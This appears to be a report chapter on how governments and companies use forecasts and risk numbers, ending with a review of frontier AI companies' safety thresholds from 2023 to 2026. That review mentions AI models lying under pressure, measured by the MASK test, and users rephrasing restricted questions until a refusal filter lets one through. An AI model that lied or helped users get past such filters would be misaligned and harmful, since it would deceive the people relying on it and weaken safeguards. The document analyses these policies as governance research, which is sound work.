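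CNAS describes one attempt to use forecasts in a real decision. Colombia had stopped spraying coca crops from the air in 2015, and the State Department's anti-narcotics bureau had to decide how much to invest in destroying them by hand. Superforecasters gave the bureau regularly updated odds on whether spraying would resume before August 2018. They thought this unlikely, as the bureau already did, so the forecasts had limited effect. The official in charge said a high probability would likely have led the bureau to spend less on manual eradication or plan it for a shorter period.

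Crowd forecasting for the American government continued outside the agencies. Georgetown University started a public platform called Foretell, which became INFER at the University of Maryland and then passed to RAND, a policy research organization. RAND relaunched it under its own name in September 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, and its website is a read-only archive. RAND has continued to study forecasting, and in May 2026 it published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), which proposes fitting forecasting to the structured techniques that analysts already use.

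### Britain and Canada

Britain started later, in April 2020, and gave the work to an office with a suitable mandate. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post created after the 2004 Butler review of British intelligence on Iraq, ran a tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that within about a year 1,300 forecasters, many of them from 41 government departments, had made more than 10,000 forecasts. INFER (2023) put the number of forecasters at 2,000 when it announced a joint project with the British.

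In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of ready-made crowd forecasting software, so it evidently meant to continue. But a former British Treasury official wrote in 2026 that the government had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar. He did not say whether anything had replaced it.

Some Canadian intelligence analysts put numerical probabilities in their reports, and Mandel and a colleague, Alan Barnes, checked them against events. They used a calibration index, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so zero is perfect. The Canadian analysts scored 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the American market scored 0.047 (about 22 points) and the American reports 0.097 (about 31 points). The Canadian questions may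 have been easier, but the Canadian record shows that ordinary analysts can give useful numbers in ordinary reports, without a market or a tournament. Mandel was still urging intelligence agencies to monitor their accuracy openly in 2019, which suggests that few did.

### Google's two markets

Companies have fewer secrets to keep from their own staff than intelligence agencies do, and they learn sooner whether a forecast was right. Google opened an internal market called Prophit in April 2005. Dan Schwarz, who later built its successor, describes both in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. About a fifth of employees placed bets over three years, and questions covered more than 60 percent of the company's quarterly goals. Prices were well calibrated overall, but traders were too optimistic about Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers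 and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that this optimism grew on days when the company's shares were rising.

Prophit, Google's internal prediction market, changed at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a senior executive post, and traders gave it a very low chance of meeting the next deadline. An executive joked to the whole company about the traders' "lack of brown-nosing". Management then made what Bo Cowgill, who co-founded the market, called hard decisions, and filled the post on time.

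The founders meant to turn Prophit into a public product, but American gambling law was an obstacle. They lobbied for an exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis had ended support for deregulation. The last markets closed in 2011. *Mantic Monday* gives a simpler reason for the closure: the founders left and nobody knew what to do with Prophit. Both accounts fit the dates. Cowgill later regretted treating the internal market as "a stepping stone to going public".

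Schwarz first tried a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. One vice president agreed that forecasts of safety measures would spread information across the company, but objected because his division wanted to restrict that information. Schwarz then launched a second market at Google, Gleangen, in April 2020. About 15,000 people had used it by late 2022, but managers rarely used it. The managers who forecast Google's need for data centers accepted that the market would be more accurate, but they cared more about having a process that hundreds of people could follow and adjust, and that was also used to decide which parts of the business got scarce computers.

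In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Six months after it began, OpenAI released ChatGPT and alarmed Google's executives. The contest's questions were about what Google would build, but the executives would have wanted to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would build. Schwarz blames himself for not finding out what managers needed.

Gleangen got permanent staff and was still running in August 2024. That year an employee of the AI company Anthropic announced that the company had started an internal prediction market for decision makers. Elsewhere the idea has spread slowly. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, and noted that businesses had been slow to use such markets in decisions despite their popularity among economists.

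### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 some of the strongest criticism of forecasting came from people who were good at it or worked to promote it. They published mainly on the online forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charity and has paid for much of the recent work on forecasting.

A trader who had once ranked first on Manifold, a public prediction site, argued that the movement should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that it had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and said this had achieved nothing comparable to its work freeing hens from cages or saving lives from malaria. He added that if forecasts were so useful, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools.

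The former Treasury official was more hopeful about the method but just as critical of how people used it. He wrote that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at, so precise forecasts on questions they have not asked are of little use to them. If an analyst did put a percentage into a minister's briefing, the staff who clear it would probably send it back as too technical. He thought numbers helped most when two people in the same meeting found their forecasts were 40 percentage points apart. Dozens of officials had told him that they did not read the large forecasting reports or had never heard of the platforms.

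The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which he founded with Tetlock and others, replied that much of its influence was not public. He said it had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American national security officials, but that he could not give details. His one public example was an institute tournament whose participants had predicted that AI models would soon master most existing tests. The funder Coefficient Giving cited the tournament when it offered grants for better tests, and told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the decision. He also pointed to citations in official reports and newspapers, and asked readers to judge the institute as they would a think tank, whose influence is hard to trace. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream", and that typical experts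 and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI.

Neither side has much evidence that an outsider can check. The critics rely on personal experience and on the lack of visible results, which proves little when the users are governments and companies that keep secrets. The institute cannot publicly document its strongest claims, although it says it has shown its funders more. A citation shows that someone noticed a forecast, but not that the forecast changed a decision. The grants for better tests come closest to showing such a change, but the forecast was only one of several influences on them. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. The chief executive's job depends on forecasting research, and the former official, who thinks practical training should take its place, had sought funding for that training.

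### What accuracy could not do

The market and the tournaments had a record of accuracy, which the DIA's percentages had lacked, but the market still lost its funding. Almost half of the insiders said colleagues had not known about the record, so better publicity might have helped. However, Google's supply managers turned down a market even though they accepted that it would be more accurate.

After the rounding test, it is no longer reasonable to claim that probabilities in politics are inherently meaningless, at least for events a few months away. The evidence also gave the British government and private funders a reason to try the methods themselves, but it gave American agencies no duty to use the forecasts and analysts no reason to cite them.

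The Google hire and the Colombian crops suggest that a forecast needs more than a good track record, which only gives people a reason to believe a surprising result. Someone also has to ask a question whose answer could change the plan. In both cases the person who saw the forecast had the power to act on it. The Google forecast was unwelcome news about a goal that executives had already set, and they changed course, while the Washington forecast confirmed the existing plan. These are only two cases, and the first is an anecdote from one of the market's founders.

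## Explanations for why organizations drop risk numbers

American intelligence agencies stopped funding a prediction market with a documented record of accuracy, while banks kept calculating value at risk (VaR) after it had missed the collapse of the mortgage market. The quality of a number therefore can't fully explain whether organizations keep using it. Historians and sociologists have proposed other explanations, but most were studying why organizations adopt numbers and procedures, and it is often less obvious what their theories imply about why organizations drop them.

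### Why officials start counting

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely on calculation when they are too politically weak to act on their own judgment. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), he thought explicit rules spread in the twentieth century because the public distrusted certain professions, not because the rules gave better results.

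Victorian actuaries were strong enough to resist uniform rules. When Parliament wanted a way to tell sound insurance companies from unsound ones, they testified that such rules would only produce "uniform errors". *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says they also warned that too much openness could alarm the public. Ravetz was struck by the book's last chapter, on high-energy physicists. They work in one of the most mathematical fields, but they decide which results to believe largely from what they know of each other.

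The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, lost that kind of trust. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that people once accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to challenge the Corps. It was also fighting the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival dam builder, and each agency produced cost-benefit analyses that suited its own mandate. These fights led to increasingly elaborate standard methods. Opponents could still negotiate the results, but now they could see what they were negotiating about.

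Porter's theory implies that an agency will drop its numbers once outsiders trust it or stop pressing it. It also implies that when distrust is strong, the agency will replace figures that depend on private expertise with figures that outsiders can check.

### Procedures for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt procedures that society considers rational because this brings legitimacy and money, whether or not the work improves. General rules often fit the actual work badly, so organizations keep the procedures but do the work separately, which the paper calls decoupling. They also avoid inspections that would reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about cure rates.

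The theory predicts decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to judge what a school has produced. By that reasoning, a bank should have trouble decoupling a trading model, which it can test every day, and little trouble decoupling an estimate of a loss expected once in 1,000 years. The NRC publicly disowned the summary of its reactor study, which fits the theory less well, because the theory predicts that an organization will keep a number and ignore it.

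In the 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for disaster plans that reassure people but could never work. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from the University of Chicago Press, Clarke gives figures from the oil industry's plans for a spill in Alaska. The plans assumed that skimmers would collect 1,000 of 4,000 barrels and that cleanup crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total recovery of 62.5 percent. Clarke says that nobody had ever recovered even 20 percent of a spill on open water. The planners had based their assumptions on small spills in sheltered water, and the government approved the plans.

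Statisticians can make the same mistake even when they aren't trying to reassure anyone. In *Why risk analysis fails*, Samuelson (2011) recalls reviewing a study of oil tankers when he was a junior federal analyst. The researchers wanted the Coast Guard to collect reports of even the smallest spills to estimate the whole distribution more precisely. When he asked how much they could learn about large spills from small ones, the lead researcher replied that Samuelson didn't understand statistics.

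Guillén (2001), in a generally favorable review, objected that Clarke wavers over whether such plans have no effect or do harm. Guillén suspected harm, because people who believe in a plan may become less watchful. Clarke and Perrow had argued similarly, using the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, that unrealistic plans help explain why organizations running risky technology fail to learn. UBS offers some support, since one of its risk committees turned down a firm limit partly because the bank trusted its other controls. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to reports written after a disaster, which he thinks are often written to show that somebody has done something.

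### Risks to the risk manager

An auditor faces the risk that a company's accounts are wrong and the risk of being sued if they are. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, calls these primary and secondary risk, and argues that organizations devote more and more effort to the second, though he doesn't blame individuals for this. For example, university teachers protect themselves by writing bland references for students, and employers then hire consultants to find the information that references no longer include.

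Producing a risk number can shield someone from blame or expose them to it. A bank officer who followed an approved model can point to it after a loss, but an analyst who put the chance of a war at 5 percent has no such defense when the war begins. If Power is right, staff will tend to welcome numbers from official procedures and avoid making personal forecasts.

Power also expected failures to lead to more measurement, because experts respond to each crisis by extending their methods. Bank regulators did this for a time, extending the rules for loans to cover trading risk and then operational risk. But in 2016 the Basel Committee proposed dropping the operational risk models altogether. In a later essay, *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) attributed part of the financial crisis to a poor understanding of "risk appetite", which he thought boards should treat as a matter of values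 as much as of metrics.

### Fraser Bank and Goethebank

Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, argues that banks of similar size use similar models so differently because of their "calculative culture", meaning how far their senior risk staff believe that models capture real risks. She closely studied two banks, to which she gave the invented names Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and interviewed staff at five others.

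Fraser's risk staff were enthusiastic about quantifying risk. They used economic capital, the maximum likely loss at a chosen probability, to judge how well each part of the bank was doing. When they revised the method, the fastest-growing and most profitable unit faced a much larger charge. Its managers attacked the method as peculiar to Fraser and accused the head of the risk team of a personal vendetta. After two years he and his team left the bank. His successor, who had worked in the same unit, produced a method that was close to the industry average and did not radically change any division's allocation. The bank kept using economic capital, but the method won unanimous approval, in November 2002, only after it had been made acceptable to the managers it was supposed to constrain.

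Goethebank's risk staff treated model results as signs of a trend. In one division, the risk committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analyses and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that nobody could quantify. The director of operational risk saw no point in calculating a figure that he was sure would be wrong when a real loss came. In 2002 the bank's model showed that the insurance division's share portfolio was getting riskier, but managers were skeptical of the model and acted only after losses had appeared in the accounts.

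Mikes also saw staff protecting themselves, as Power would expect. Risk officers at two other banks had defined their job as measuring risks, not deciding strategy. After the losses of the financial crisis, they could use that definition to deflect criticism. One of them said "it's not my job" about the decisions that might have avoided the losses.

Culture can change, however. *Risk Management* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) reports that Goldman Sachs stopped relying on VaR during the mortgage crisis, when losses came far more often than the model predicted, and instead looked at the current market value of its mortgage holdings every day. It also describes a change at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's planetary missions. After losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one because of a mix-up between English and metric units, the laboratory hired an engineer, Gentry Lee, to challenge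 project teams about everything that could go wrong. His reviews rank the ten worst risks by judgment rather than calculated probability, and his staff can recommend against a launch. Lee believed he would never have received this authority without the failures.

### Simpler reasons

One simple explanation is that a number makes it easier for other people to prove its author wrong. Gilbert White, a geographer who studied floods, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White* that the Corps's staff avoided subjects such as wildlife and recreation because they had no training in them and didn't want outside specialists to criticize the results. Their caution may have been wise. In a survey of 60 firms that Samuelson cites, most experts gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure of, but the ranges contained the right answer far less often.

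Numbers can also threaten an expert's authority. The company that developed the American credit score once offered doctors free models of heart attack risk, and none of those it approached accepted. Loan officers also resisted its scores, but lenders now use them for almost all home mortgages. A bank can overrule its loan officers and soon learns which borrowers have stopped paying, while most doctors in the 1960s had no boss with similar power and information.

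A second simple reason is that sponsors leave, as General Wilson left the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the founders of Google's first prediction market left Google. Managers may also dislike the estimate, as NASA's did when a contractor put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5 percent. In other cases, the people who could use a number never ask for it. And when capital or bonuses depend on the number, staff have a reason to distort it, as JPMorgan's traders tried to do.

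Kaplan and Mikes add that in the disasters they studied, the warning signs had repeatedly reached someone who could have acted. That would make inaction a bigger problem than missing information. They admit that this is easier to see in hindsight. After a disaster, investigators look for the warning that managers ignored, but they seldom count the ignored warnings that led to no harm.

### Or the numbers were bad

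An organization might drop a risk number because the number is no good. But the explanations above are all based on the assumption that dropping a number was a mistake, or at least that it needs a special cause.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems as complex as a nuclear reactor, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread too fast for operators to work out what is happening. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can add up only the combinations its analysts have thought of, and at Davis-Besse they had not thought of the corrosion. Adding a safeguard may even create new combinations.

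John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation and nuclear power, argues more generally in *Rational Accidents* that an estimate of an extremely low accident rate is never as objective as it looks. Engineers can't run a new machine for billions of hours before they sell it, so they have to infer its reliability from tests and models. Somebody must then judge whether the tests resemble real use closely enough, and no calculation can settle that.

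Both arguments apply most strongly to a system's total risk. They matter less to an engineer comparing two pumps, who only needs to know which is better. Neither is evidence that judgment would do better without numbers. NASA's managers estimated one shuttle failure in 100,000 flights without doing a calculation.

Downer's other work weakens the idea that organizations drop bad risk numbers. After the Fukushima meltdowns, he observed, defenders of reactor risk estimates said that their own reactors were different, that the Japanese had broken the rules, or that engineers had since fixed the problem. Any of these replies may be true, but together they can be used to defend an estimate after almost any accident. Downer has therefore given a good reason to abandon such numbers and evidence that organizations often keep them.

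### Eleven explanations and six cases

In the table, "fits" means the explanation agrees with the main facts about why the numbers lasted or disappeared. "Partly" means it accounts for only some of those facts or rests on limited evidence. "Fails" means the facts count against it, and "silent" means there is too little evidence to tell. The table includes VaR as a number that lasted, so an explanation has to account for its survival.

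| Explanation | Reactor study | DIA percentages, 1976 | NASA | VaR | Operational-loss models | Intelligence market and tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust makes officials use numbers that outsiders can check (Porter) | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| Organizations keep numbers for legitimacy, apart from the work (Meyer and Rowan) | Partly | Silent | Fits | Fails | Partly | Partly |
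| Numbers reassure people without guiding action (Clarke) | Fits | Fails | Fits | Partly | Silent | Fails |
| Staff use numbers, or avoid them, to escape blame (Power) | Partly | Silent | Partly | Partly | Silent | Partly |
| It depends on how far risk staff trust models (Mikes) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fails | Partly |
| Staff avoid numbers that could prove them wrong | Partly | Silent | Silent | Fails | Fails | Partly |
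| Numbers go when their sponsors go | Fails | Partly | Silent | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Managers drop numbers that bring bad news | Fails | Silent | Fits | Partly | Silent | Fails |
| Numbers fade when no user asks for them | Fails | Partly | Partly | Fits | Silent | Fits |
| Staff bend numbers tied to money | Fails | Fails | Silent | Fits | Partly | Fails |
| Organizations drop bad numbers (Perrow, Downer) | Partly | Silent | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fails |

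Porter's explanation fits the cases best, but mostly because it explains why organizations adopt risk numbers. Congress and a federal court pushed the Atomic Energy Commission into a reactor study, and an outside committee urged NASA to adopt PRA after Challenger. The theory also fits what happened to the operational-loss models. Regulators distrusted the banks' private estimates and replaced them with a formula that anyone with the accounts can check. The theory explains less about the intelligence market. Outsiders had demanded numbers after the Iraq weapons failure, but nobody outside made the agencies keep the market.

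Power's explanation, that staff are protecting themselves from blame, fits almost any outcome, because they can do so either by producing a number or by refusing to. This is partly a weakness, since the explanation can be tested only when it specifies who would be blamed. At NASA, managers feared that an unfavorable estimate would hurt the agency, though that fear is hard to distinguish from a simple dislike of bad news.

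The departure of sponsors, a popular explanation, fits most of these cases poorly. The NRC disowned the reactor study's summary while Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day, was its director of research. Banks kept calculating a daily risk figure after the J.P. Morgan chairman who had asked his staff for one retired. The explanation does fit the intelligence market, which no office wanted to run after its research sponsor was done with it. It may also fit the DIA's percentages, though they apparently outlasted their sponsors by about two years. Most entries in the DIA's column are missing or partial, so that case is weak evidence for any theory.

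Unwelcome results best explain NASA's early retreat from quantitative risk assessment. They can't explain the treatment of the reactor study, because the NRC liked that study's results and publicized them. Poor quality only partly explains that case, because the main fault of the study's summary was how it presented the results.

In the two banking cases, regulators seem to have found it easier to accept a number that sometimes fails a test than one that nobody can test. VaR was badly wrong in 2007 and 2008, but the banks could see the problem in daily tests and revise their models. The Basel Committee replaced VaR in the capital rules, but banks kept using it for their own limits. Nobody could show whether the operational-loss models were right, and the committee abandoned them.

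### Rain, airliners and dikes

Five of the six cases are mainly about numbers that organizations dropped, so a feature they all share might be just as common among numbers that lasted. Kaplan and Mikes, by contrast, chose organizations whose risk systems had survived for at least five years and had the support of top managers, so they can't show what happens without that support. Three fields outside these cases provide a rough check.

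The U.S. Weather Bureau began publishing the chance of rain nationwide in 1965, and its successor still does. In the 1970s, the researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that forecasters' probabilities closely matched how often it rained. The match had not been close in the small sample that Glenn Brier examined in 1950. Forecasters see the outcome within a day or so and can adjust their later forecasts. Millions of people have some use for the probability, though nobody is required to act on it.

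Aircraft makers work under a legal duty. American and European rules require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", and official guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways for its systems to cause a disaster:

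1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights cannot confirm the result. Designers must also prevent any single system failure from destroying the aircraft, however unlikely they think that failure is. Downer argues that airliners are safe mainly because makers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous amount of flying and from careful accident investigations. If he is right, people credit the calculation with some of the safety that comes from experience, as Meyer and Rowan might have expected. The calculation can also mislead. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if a flight-control program on the 737 MAX activated by mistake, so it put the fault in a less serious class. The program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress tightened the oversight of certification afterward,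 but the one-in-a-billion figure is still in use.

Dutch flood standards come closest to a binding limit on the risk of a rare disaster. After a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, a government committee recommended that the dikes protecting the most populous part of the coast withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Flood standards became law in 1996. Since 2017 the law has limited the chance of flooding itself for each stretch of dike. One aim is to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood to no more than one in 100,000 for everyone living behind the dikes.

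The committee had less than a century of systematic tide records, so it extrapolated about as far beyond its data as the banks did with their operational losses. But the government prescribes the water levels and the calculation method, so a regional water board that doesn't want to pay for a higher dike can't choose a curve that gives lower estimates, as a bank could. The boards must also assess their dikes regularly. An assessment completed in 2011 found that about a third of the main flood defenses fell short of the standard, and a national program pays much of the cost of strengthening them.

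Rain forecasts get frequent feedback, aircraft estimates get some from accidents and near misses, and the Dutch dike standard gets hardly any. In each field, though, a permanent organization has the job of producing or reviewing the number, and somebody needs it for a decision. Dike builders have to choose a height, so they need a design water level even if they doubt the statistics. A legal duty also helps keep the aircraft and dike numbers in use when staff change, but it isn't enough on its own. Banks' operational risk models were part of the capital rules too, and they were still dropped.

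### Computed, consulted or binding

Porter's theory is most useful for numbers that an organization merely computes. Outside pressure often explains why somebody orders the calculation, and when the pressure ends, the work can stop without a dramatic failure. Meyer and Rowan explain cases where the work continues but nobody reads the result. Clarke's explanation applies when the organization publishes a risk figure to calm people, as the NRC did. A mistake in the figure then embarrasses the organization and gives it a reason to disown more of the analysis than the mistake itself.

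The best-supported explanation for why organizations drop numbers that managers are supposed to consult is that nobody with a decision to make asks for them. This fits the intelligence market and also explains why VaR, which began with a chairman's request, survived. Sponsors also matter, but mainly when no office, published method or legal duty can take their place. PRA had manuals and paying users by the 1990s, so it no longer depended on Levine or Rasmussen. The culture that Mikes describes affects how much weight managers give a number more than whether the organization keeps it. An unwelcome number is at real risk of being dropped when a project's political support depends on optimism, as it did at NASA, but Google's executives acted on an unwelcome forecast while they still had time to meet their goal.

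Binding risk numbers seldom lack users, because a rule requires people to use them. Their main problems are that people bend them and that they are hard to check, and each problem makes the other worse. A trader who bends a VaR model risks failing the next year's tests, but a bank that picks a convenient curve to estimate its once-in-1,000-years loss risks very little. Perrow's and Downer's objections also apply most strongly to binding limits, because a limit depends on the total, which is the number they distrust most. The Dutch law is the main evidence that such a limit can last despite these problems. It prescribes the method that the dike's owner must use, and public money is usually available to raise a dike that fails the test.

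## Thresholds in AI company policies and AI law, 2023 to 2026

Dutch law limits the yearly chance that a flood kills someone living behind a dike. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models) have set themselves safety limits, but nearly all of these describe what a model can do without addressing how likely it is to cause harm. The laws that followed mostly require companies to publish such limits and keep to them.

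### Helping a novice make a weapon

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, divides biological and chemical risk into three tiers. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. This is a capability threshold, a limit defined by what a model can do. A company can test whether a model has reached it by giving novices laboratory tasks with and without the model.

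A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000. Suppose 20 novices a year seriously attempt such an attack, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without the model. The yearly chance of an attack is then about

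20 × 1/100,000 = 1/5,000.

If the model raises each novice's chance of success by half, the added risk is half of one in 5,000, or one in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. But if 200 novices try each year, an increase of only 5 percent reaches the limit. A laboratory trial can estimate how much the model helps a novice, but not how many novices will try to kill thousands of people.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and make its decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. They considered risk thresholds more principled, because a capability threshold alone doesn't show how much harm the company is prepared to accept. But they thought estimates of AI risk were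 still too unreliable to determine decisions directly. In the example, the limit of one in 10,000 would become a rule against raising novices' success rate by more than 50 percent. If the company later found that 200 novices try each year, it would know to tighten the rule to 5 percent. They also argued that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

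The NRC made a similar substitution when it derived a limit on core damage from its health goals, so that plant owners would not have to calculate deaths. AI companies have generally adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk goals behind them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explained in 2025 that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. That is a good reason to base decisions on capabilities, but a company could still state how much risk it had in mind when it chose its thresholds.

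### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones largely undefined. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

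The 2023 policy contained one numerical safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) short of a dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic recorded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. In the next version of the policy, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, described the problem with the margin, and added that numerical predictions might become necessary.

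In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so any of them could have chosen a probability. Twelve companies eventually published policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies tend to include conditions for halting development and an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities during tests.

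### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies for the research group SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and several measured their risk against that of their competitors. If every company measures risk this way, they can all become less safe while still following their policies.

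Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score 75 percent on risk governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while methods of analyzing AI risk still have to be developed.

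This partly excuses the companies, but it excuses them less on risk tolerance, because a board can decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can calculate whether a model exceeds it. The NRC chose its health goals even though nobody could observe whether a plant met them.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and they measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. SaferAI's staff helped write the risk management scheme behind the criteria. Under that scheme, a good policy states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so a company that rejects this approach will lose marks however carefully it tests its models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, with 33 indicators in six areas in the edition that Stelling and colleagues describe, but it covers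 the policies in less detail.

### One answer in 20, one lie in two

Company policies do contain some figures, but these measure other things than the probability of a disaster:

| Figure | Company | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold margin in training compute | Anthropic, 2023 | How early a test gives warning |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | xAI, 2025 | How well a model refuses dangerous questions |
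| Fewer than 1 in 2 dishonest answers | xAI, 2025 | How often a model lies under pressure |
| Two years of AI progress in one year | Anthropic, 2026 | How much a model speeds up AI research |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | OpenAI, 2026 | How large a harm must be to count |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a numerical rule for releasing models. In a framework dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria". For the first, it had worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio to write a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones.

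This figure describes a filter, and the filter's effect on risk depends on how it fails. If every rephrasing of a question has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a persistent user has a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. If the model instead always answers the same 5 percent of questions, the risk depends on which questions those are. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many users would try to make a weapon or how much the answers would help them.

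The other limit used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent. It listed this limit under the risk of losing control of a model, but did not explain why that risk would be acceptable with a model that lied in 49 percent of cases.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called both thresholds "near-meaningless". It discussed an earlier version of the framework with the same limits. xAI had played down a MASK result for one of its coding models, arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant. The result apparently broke the limit, which made no exception for coding models. The post also criticized xAI for not disclosing whether it met its limit on restricted questions.

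Both figures had disappeared from the next framework, dated June 30, 2026, which left outsiders with fewer limits to check. xAI (2026) now promises more risk estimation than before. It says it will estimate the probability and severity of each harm with "state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" and release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it gives no probability and no maximum. It says it reviews the "risk tiers" for each category but doesn't list any. It also concedes that the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict directly.

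### Anthropic's third version

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had crossed its capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". On February 10 the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that contained the thresholds.

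The industry had based its thresholds on capabilities because they were easier to measure than risk, but capabilities were proving hard to measure too. Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

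Anthropic's two further reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which RAND judged that nobody could yet meet the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It moved its most demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers with one about a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

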